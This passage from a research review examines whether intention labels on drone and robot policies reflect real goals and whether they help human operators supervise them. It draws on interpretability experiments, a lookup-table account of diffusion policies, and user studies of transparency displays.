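The random edits were about as large as the real ones but pointed in arbitrary directions. They worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so disturbing a network in almost any way can send an agent down another route. This control makes a success rate of 56% much less impressive than it would otherwise seem.

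### Why reading is weaker than editing

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, as with the robot arms that ignored a changed instruction. Suppose the drone's camera detects heat at site A, but the drone always goes to the warm room because its door is open. A probe trained on past flights will find the temperature in the activations and predict the destination perfectly.

Editing a policy's activations directly tests whether it uses the information the label describes. If writing "site B" into the activations sends the drone to B, those activations can control its behaviour. This isn't conclusive, because the edit may push the activations to values that never occur in normal flight. It may also change activations close to the motor output, so that the supposed goal is only a command to turn left. The Sokoban edits are strong evidence because they changed a whole sequence of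 later moves, as Bush and colleagues had specified beforehand, and the agent still solved the puzzle.

The Sokoban agent isn't a generative policy, and its network has a separate place for each square of the board, which makes a plan much easier to find. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

Makowski and colleagues provide some evidence from DualVLN, in which a language model interprets the scene and a diffusion model generates the movement. They raised the activity of neurons associated with the word "forward" and suppressed those associated with "turn". Forward moves increased by 3% and left turns fell by 19%, but right turns fell by less than 1%. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left turns by 8% and reduced right turns by 3%. Edits to the language model therefore affect the movements that the diffusion model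 generates. However, the effects are uneven, come from only five episodes, and concern directions of movement rather than destinations or purposes.

The other edit had a larger effect. AwareVLN sometimes reasons in writing before it acts, but with an unfamiliar camera it did so in only 3% of its decisions. Adding one direction to its activations raised this to 100%, while a random direction had no such effect. In just over 40 trials on a real robot, success rose from 37% to 74%. Part of that gain may come from a second try, because an operator applied the edit only after the robot had failed. The edit controls whether the model reasons, but it doesn't show what the model is trying to reach.

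### Could a table of recordings do the same?

Behaviour is not evidence of a goal if a mechanism without one would produce the same behaviour. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a mechanism for diffusion policies trained on few demonstrations, arguing that the policy finds the training image most similar to the current camera image and replays the actions recorded with it.

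They trained a standard diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in 30 different places. To measure replay, they compared each generated action sequence τ with the closest recorded one, τ₁, and the second closest, τ₂:

similarity = 1 − s(τ, τ₁) / s(τ₁, τ₂)

where s is the average distance between two sequences. If the two recordings are 10 centimetres apart and the new sequence runs halfway between them, the similarity is 0.5. If it stays within half a centimetre of one recording, the similarity is 0.95.

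If the policy had learned to reach for the cup, it should have blended its demonstrations when the cup stood between two familiar places. Instead, it produced a sequence that closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations. When it saw unfamiliar objects, it tended to fall back on the same one or two demonstrations. Even when He and colleagues showed it pictures of a cat and a dog, it produced a sequence very close to a demonstrated grasp.

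They then built an explicit lookup table. A small network turns the camera images and the arm's position into a short code, and the program finds the nearest stored code and runs the actions stored with it. On relatively small datasets, this matched the diffusion policy's performance with 0.34% of the computing time and 0.85% of the memory. The robot can still react to changes because it looks up a new action sequence whenever the old one ends.

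Equal performance alone wouldn't prove that the diffusion policy works like a lookup table, since two different mechanisms can succeed equally often. The cups in new places are better evidence because the two accounts predict different movements there. But this was a single task with one demonstration per position, and robots that learn from far larger datasets may behave differently. He and colleagues illustrate the effect of dataset size with a large diffusion model trained on points from the outline of a star. The model reproduced its training points when it had 20 of them, but learned the whole outline when it had 100,000. They think robot policies could also move beyond reproducing their training examples with enough data, but that this was beyond the state of the art in 2025.

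In one test by Yu and colleagues, all the demonstrations turned right, but their system also recovered an equally good left turn. This doesn't establish that the policy itself went beyond its demonstrations, because the system includes an optimiser that repairs unusual plans after sampling, and the left turn may have come from the optimiser.

### What "intends" can mean for a policy that replays

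Suppose the drone's policy is a table of this kind, and the current camera image matches the start of recorded flight 17, whose pilot was going to site A to check a heat source. The drone repeats the pilot's movements. The pilot had the intention on the label months ago, but nothing in the drone represents the heat source as a reason to go anywhere.

Arguably, this hardly matters to the operator, who can still use "heading for site A" to predict where the drone will be in a minute. The label is also much easier to use than a list of coordinates or a recording number. People say a lift is "going to the fifth floor" without thinking it has desires. If a label is short, usually right and helps the operator decide where to send the next drone, it is useful even if the drone has no inner goal.

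This is a good defence of the predictive reading as long as the situation resembles the recordings. The prediction is less reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an operator would most like to reason from the drone's purpose. If the heat source moves, a drone that seeks heat should follow it, while a drone that replays flight 17 will go to the old room. The word "intends" encourages the operator to expect the drone to follow the heat.

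A lookup table can give an unusually faithful explanation, such as "repeating flight 17, recorded on the way to site A". The version by He et al. also raises a warning when the current view is too far from every stored one. The operator would then know which recording the drone is following and when to stop trusting it.

### Testing the search drone

To test the label "heading for site A to check the heat source", an engineer could place the simulated drone in front of the wall, draw 100 plans and fly each to its end. The engineer would then switch off the heat source, leave the door and lighting unchanged, and repeat the runs with the same starting noise, since new noise alone could change the destination. Suppose 80 of the first 100 runs end at A. If 78 still do without the heat, the stated reason is probably wrong, unless something else at A serves as a backup reason to go there. If only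 30 do, the heat affects where the drone goes.

If the drone writes its reason before it plans, the engineer can replace "site A" with "site B" in that text and compare the effect with that of paraphrasing the text or shuffling its words. If the destination changes only when the site is replaced, that would show that the text steers the drone. If nothing changes, the operator can't redirect the drone by correcting its text, though the text may still name the right cause.

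A probe inside the network might predict "A" or "B" while the drone is still in front of the wall, before its path shows where it is going. The engineer would then write "B" into the activations and block the usual corridor to B. If the drone finds another way to B, it has something that functions as a destination. If it turns towards the blocked corridor and hovers there, it has probably received only a command to turn.

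None of this rules out a table of recordings. A replaying drone would also change its plan when the heat disappears, because the new image would match a different recording. To tell whether the drone is seeking heat or replaying recordings, the engineer needs a situation that no recording covers, such as a heat source in a third room, C, that no pilot ever visited. A drone that seeks heat should go to C, provided it can recognise the heat there and has a clear way in. If the drone instead flies to A along almost the same path as flight 17, it is replaying that flight.

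## What do intention labels do for the people who supervise drones and other agents?

A person who supervises a dozen drones can't fly them all by hand, so the operator's job is to notice a wrong plan in time to stop it, choose among the options the system offers, and know when to leave the drones alone. Even an accurate and faithful intention label helps only if it improves these decisions, and only experiments with people can show whether it does.

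*NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes a Ukrainian command centre where one operator supervises several drones at once. Fink and Westlake help develop such systems. In their account, screens show the drones moving into contested airspace and the pictures they send back. Software works out which drone is best placed to continue the mission, given its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator assesses the pictures, confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* likewise reports 2026 flight trials of a system that puts a group of drones under a single operator.

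Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of drones one person can supervise varies widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. This number can be low. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulated surveillance mission in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload was above the acceptable level for most of the mission, and performance suffered most when the operator also had to communicate.

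Hunt and colleagues tested how well people can keep track of a swarm. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through, and the viewer had to name its colour and then rate the workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm grew or shrank by only a few drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed. After a small decrease, however, participants tended to rate the workload higher than people who had just watched a swarm of the same size. Adding eight drones lowered accuracy, and removing eight raised it. In practice a computer could report a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, and the operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

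Intervening can itself strain the supervisor. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model. Their physiological signs of pressure stayed fairly stable when the swarm could carry out a task immediately, but rose when a sequence of subtasks failed and the volunteers had to go back to the language model.

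An operator who checks 12 search drones in turn, for two seconds each, would get back to the first drone after 24 seconds. In that time, the drone planner of Valuev and colleagues could produce about 130 new plans. The operator therefore can't approve each plan, but could still check a destination or a purpose that lasts for a minute.

Some displays for supervising teams leave out intentions. In *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) trained simulated units to build a shared picture of each unit's position, health and weapons, with an error below 5%. They left the units' intentions to future work and didn't test the picture with human operators.

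### Showing the plan, the reasons and the expected result

Research on this problem began before diffusion policies, under the name of transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises a widely used model with three levels. For the search drone, they might look like this:

- **Level 1, goals and proposed actions:** "Heading for site A."
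- **Level 2, reasoning:** "Site A is warmer than site B."
- **Level 3, projected outcome and its uncertainty:** "Arrival in 40 seconds, with a 10% chance of losing radio contact."

A short intention label usually stops at level 1. Level 2 makes a causal claim and level 3 a predictive one.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential early experiment with several uncrewed vehicles and concludes that transparency improved performance without additional drawbacks. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which transparency helped operators and increased their trust, but adding information about uncertainty didn't increase trust further.

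*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a larger experiment with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, the student picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily each could be detected. A program recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions the display showed only how much weight the program gave each factor. In the other half it also showed the program's calculations and the projected effects of conditions such as rain.

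With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately and decided faster. They also reported a lower workload and more trust. This is good evidence that an explanation can help without slowing people down.

About half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did use the information. When the program was only somewhat confident, they took longer to decide and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct.

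That result depends on a distinction that matters for intention labels, between getting better at telling good advice from bad and simply agreeing more often. In two earlier experiments by members of the same group, transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, but more by leading them to accept correct advice than by helping them reject wrong advice.

A follow-up, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit. It reported two experiments, the first with 73 students and 150 missions each. The program was right 80% of the time. The fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When students could choose how much to see, they asked for the fuller display in 41% of missions, mainly those they found difficult, and this didn't improve accuracy either. However, when the researchers pooled their experiments to date, the fuller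 display improved accuracy and reduced workload.

These explanations showed the program's own calculation, which a label on a diffusion policy usually does not. If the program had left the rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, and a careful student could spot the mistake. An operator who reads a label such as "heading for site A to check the heat source" has nothing comparable to check.

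Transparency may similarly help people supervise drone swarms. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment with a simulated swarm. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, and they rejected its mistakes more often when their trust came mainly from its transparency.

### When explanations become easier to accept

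*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether plain-language explanations are better than charts. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, checked a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the program's verdicts, another could explore charts of the evidence, and the third could question a language model with access to the same evidence.

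All participants checked the same 20 alerts, and the program had judged 14 of them correctly and 6 wrongly. Participants made one decision before using their display and another afterwards. Correct switching is how often they adopted the program's correct verdict after a wrong first decision. Self-reliance is how often they kept a correct first decision when the program was wrong.

| Measure | Verdict only | Charts | Conversation |
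|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct switching | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the conversation group scored barely above the 70% that a participant would have got by accepting every verdict.

The averages also indicate that the improvement with explanations came from participants accepting more correct verdicts, not from rejecting more wrong ones. If participants simply accepted or rejected each verdict, those without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the 6 wrong ones. With charts, participants accepted 13 correct verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones. With the conversation, they accepted 13 correct verdicts and 4.8 wrong ones.

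The ratings gave little sign of this. Average trust was 4.23 for the conversation and 4.20 for the charts, and participants rated the conversation slightly more useful. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people less likely to check the evidence. Their statistical tests compare all three groups together, so the difference between charts and conversation is less certain than the effect of explanations. The study reports no response times or workload scores. Its task concerned cyberattacks rather than flight plans, but a drone operator similarly has to decide whether to accept a machine's conclusion.

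Explanations of robot teams have worked better when they show what is uncertain. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports two experiments on this. The first compared separate graphs for each robot with a table of tasks and ordering rules. The table also showed the three most common team plans from 100 simulated runs and how often each occurred. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the table and 3.1 with the graphs, and response times were similar.

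The table helped participants answer more questions than the graphs did, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or easier to understand. Ratings can therefore fail to reflect a benefit as well as a danger.

The second experiment tested written answers to questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?". The new method separated what must happen first from what may need to happen first, while the older one listed only definite conditions. All 21 participants used both kinds of answer, and they predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new ones. The extra "may" conditions didn't slow them down. However, participants in both experiments answered survey questions about small simulated worlds. Nobody had to stop a robot in time, and neither experiment measured workload.

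### Turning a decision tree into sentences

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain an agent's moves without access to its network. In their main test, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms. The engineer clears rubble, and the medic rescues any victims. The method has three steps:

1. A program trains a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the agent's choices.
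2. For a particular move, the program follows the tree to its answer and lists the conditions it checked on the way, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
3. A language model receives this list, a description of the game and a few worked examples, and writes an explanation.

If the tree checks only which rooms remain unexplored and ignores the visible rubble, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring first. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ambiguous situations, where an engineer or medic who put searching first would make the same move as one who put rescue first. When the agent was really searching, explanations based on the tree were right 90% of the time. Without the tree, GPT-4 was never right in these cases, even with examples of the agent's recorded behaviour, because it assumed the agent would rescue people as soon as possible.

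The specific destination was harder to identify. When a searching agent was heading to a distant room, the explanations identified its strategy in 90% of cases but its exact goal in only 25%, with 20 cases for each figure. An operator could have learned that the engineer was exploring but still expected it in the wrong room.

The language model also sometimes hallucinated, meaning it stated things that weren't true. Zhang and colleagues found far fewer hallucinations with the tree than without it, but they give the rates only in a chart. Giving the model examples of recorded behaviour sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information about behaviour.

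They then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent and predicted its next move. After reading an explanation and marking any errors in it, they predicted again. In a separate task, they chose the more helpful explanation from each pair.

Explanations based on the tree led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, explanations based on recorded examples, or a plain list of the tree's conditions. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher, depending on the comparison, though the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison. Predictions were about as good with explanations from a human expert, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Zhang and colleagues do not report response times or workload.

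Less encouragingly, participants didn't significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on recorded examples, although the example-based ones led to worse predictions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

Participants also couldn't reliably detect hallucinations. The statements they marked as wrong had no significant relationship to the ones that were wrong. Asking operators to watch for false labels is therefore a weak safeguard, at least when they can check the labels only against the movement.

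This method would need changes before it could explain a diffusion policy. Like a policy graph, the tree needs a structured list of facts instead of camera images. It also gives only one answer for each situation. If the search drone passes the wall equally often on the left and right, the tree can match at most half of its choices. Zhang and colleagues' system gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent agree, so if the tree always answered "left", the operator would get explanations only for left turns.

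### Seeing purpose in random movement

People may infer a purpose even when nobody supplies a label. In *Evaluating the Potential of Drone Swarms in Nonverbal HRI Communication*, Grispino, Lyons and Nguyen (2020) showed 15 students three small drones flying in rectangles of different sizes. The students took a few steps in different directions during the flight. The drones weren't coordinated and didn't respond to the students, but nearly all the students felt that the drones had followed them in some way.

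When Grispino and colleagues asked what the movements meant, however, ten of the 15 said they meant nothing. The other five thought the drones intended to follow them, and one described the drones as predators and themselves as prey. The instruction to look for a meaning also encouraged such answers. The experiment shows that people easily see a connection between their own movements and a drone's, but only a minority of the students inferred an intention from it.

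In the same study, an arrow of drones meant to direct people left or right scored about the same for perceived intelligence as the random flight. An X-shaped group that moved to block the students scored much higher, and every student saw a purpose in it, although a hidden experimenter was controlling its responses. The impression of purpose seems to have come from how the drones reacted, which is a poor guide to their internal processing.

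Newer work on swarms, such as *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), examines the traits people see in robots rather than the robots' goals. The interviews by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant because they show people accepting a purpose that doesn't match the behaviour they see.

### How a convincing label can leave accuracy unchanged

Suppose a share r of the drones' plans is good. The operator accepts a share h of the good plans and rejects a share c of the bad ones. The share of correct decisions is then

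accuracy = r · h + (1 − r) · c

Suppose 80 out of 100 plans are good. Without labels, the operator accepts 80% of the good plans and rejects 60% of the bad ones, which makes 64 + 12 = 76 correct decisions. With a convincing label on every plan, the operator accepts 90% of the good plans but rejects only 20% of the bad ones, which again makes 72 + 4 = 76 correct decisions.

The operator now approves 88% of the drones' plans instead of 72%, and probably feels more confident. The operator's accuracy hasn't changed, but the number of bad plans approved has risen from 8 to 16. If approving a bad plan causes a crash and rejecting a good one causes a short delay, the labels have made things worse.

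This happens when labels are equally convincing for good and bad plans. If 95% of good plans and 95% of bad plans get a sensible-sounding purpose, the operator can't use the label to tell them apart. If a plan had an 80% chance of being good before the operator read its label, it still has an 80% chance afterwards, even though the reason given in the label feels like evidence.

A language model can write a plausible purpose for almost any path, so fluent labels are especially likely to lead operators to accept wrong plans. A test should therefore include wrong plans and count how many operators accept with and without labels. Asking operators whether they trust or like the display can't replace that count.

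### What should the display show?

The best-supported choice is to show several possible intentions with their probabilities, such as "site A 60%, site B 30%, neither 10%", instead of a single label. If the program computes these figures from a batch of samples, the display is also less likely to flip each time the drone draws a new plan. The closest design researchers have tested with people is the table of three team plans with their frequencies. It worked better than separate graphs, but it differed from them in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much the frequencies helped.

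For a team, the probabilities should belong to joint plans, not to each robot separately, as they did in the graphs.

Identifying what is uncertain also seems more useful than giving a general level of confidence. People made better predictions when an explanation specified which task might have to come first, whereas "somewhat confident" only made them more suspicious of all advice, good and bad. By analogy, "may turn to site B if the door is shut" is probably a better warning than "confidence: medium", though nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

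The predicted path is a sensible addition because the operator can check it against what the drone does next, but the evidence for it is indirect. The fuller displays in the vehicle experiments included projected outcomes, but they also added the program's reasoning. Both the simple and the fuller displays had a line from each vehicle to its search area, so the experiments don't show whether the line helps. For a generative policy, the display would need to show a set of possible paths, and there seems to be no published test of such a display with drone operators. The display would also have to keep up with the drone, which is difficult if each narration takes 3.7 seconds, as in FOREWARN.

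Letting the labeller signal that no label fits could address the problem of equally convincing labels. Suppose again that 80% of plans are good, and that the labeller withholds a label from half of the bad plans but only 5% of the good ones. A plan with a label then has an 88% chance (0.76/0.86) of being good. A plan without one has a 71% chance (0.10/0.14) of being bad, so it deserves the operator's attention.

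Several systems could already signal that no label fits. Policy graphs leave gaps when no listed intention passes the threshold, and Yuan and colleagues' system can choose "none of the above". But none of the experiments described here tested such a signal with people supervising drones. The closest evidence comes from confidence warnings. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study of aircraft icing in which many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct. Operators might similarly treat "no label fits" as an order to stop the drone, when it should prompt them to look at the camera image.

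Making operators think before they accept a label may also help. Nguyen and colleagues recommend features that encourage people to check the evidence. But their participants had already made a decision before using the display, and those in the conversation group still gave up most of their correct decisions when the program was wrong. Having operators decide first is evidently not enough. The display also has to make it easy to see when the label is wrong, for instance by showing the temperature at site A next to a label that gives heat as the drone's reason for going there.
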